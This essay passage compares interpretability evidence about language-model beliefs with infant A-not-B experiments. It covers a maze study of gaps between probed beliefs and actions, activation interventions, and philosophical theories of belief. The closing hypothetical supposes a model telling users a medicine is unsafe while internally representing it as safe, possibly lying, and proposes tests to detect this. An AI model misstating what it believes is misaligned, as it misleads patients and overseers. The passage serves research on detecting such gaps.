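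In three examples, the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. An infant who reaches to A after showing some memory of B does something similar. But the model started each decision with no record of its earlier moves, so a habit of moving in that direction can't explain its mistake. The evidence also differs, since an infant's longer looking is another kind of behaviour, not a direct reading of her internal state.

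Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure how often actions and beliefs disagree. They inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each position, then calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{expected value of the best move} - \text{expected value of the chosen move}$$

using the probes' estimate of the model's beliefs about its position. If the best move is worth 0.9 and the chosen one 0.3, the gap is 0.6. The average gap was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned in words. Surprisingly, the probes found its location less accurately after it had reasoned, so it doesn't seem to have acted more consistently because it had a clearer idea of where it was.

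These averages depend on how well the researchers inferred the model's values. Their estimates predicted only 29% of its immediate moves and 45% of its moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. Some of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from poor estimates of the model's values rather than a failure to act on what it knew.

Still, other evidence suggests that models can have information that their answers don't reflect. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that a probe could read the direction of cause and effect from models' activations even though their yes-or-no answers didn't express it. The same probe worked on questions about made-up things, so it wasn't just detecting familiar words. A model's wrong answer, like an infant's reach to A, is therefore poor evidence that the relevant information is missing.

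Language models have a great advantage over infants as research subjects because a researcher can return a model to exactly the same state, change one part of its activations and ask the same question again. An infant who has searched at A has made one more reach and seen an empty well, so she starts the next trial in a slightly different state. Researchers also can't remove her record of the toy at B to see whether she then stops looking there.

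This advantage doesn't guarantee a clear result. In the maze, Okcu and colleagues could redirect the model by giving it reasoning from another decision, but changing its activations had little effect on its moves, even where probes could read those activations well. The model may have made little use of the information the probes found when choosing its moves.

A probe's reading alone therefore can't establish a belief on any of the three theories, because all of them make whether information counts as a belief depend on what the model does with it. The model's answers can be enough for an interpretivist, and for a dispositionalist who doesn't require feelings, but only if they cover many wordings and tasks and include responses to attempts to get the model to drop a role. For a representationalist, even a wide range of answers is only indirect evidence.

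Suppose a model says a medicine is unsafe, but a probe indicates that it represents "this medicine is safe" as true. The model might be lying or playing a cautious doctor, or the probe might be detecting that the sentence sounds plausible. Researchers could ask the model to work out a dose for a patient, offer it a bet on the results of a trial, and tell it to stop playing any role. They could then change the activations that the probe reads and repeat these tests. If the model's advice and bets changed as we would expect if it had changed its mind about the medicine, it would be reasonable to treat the probe's reading as evidence of what the model believes.
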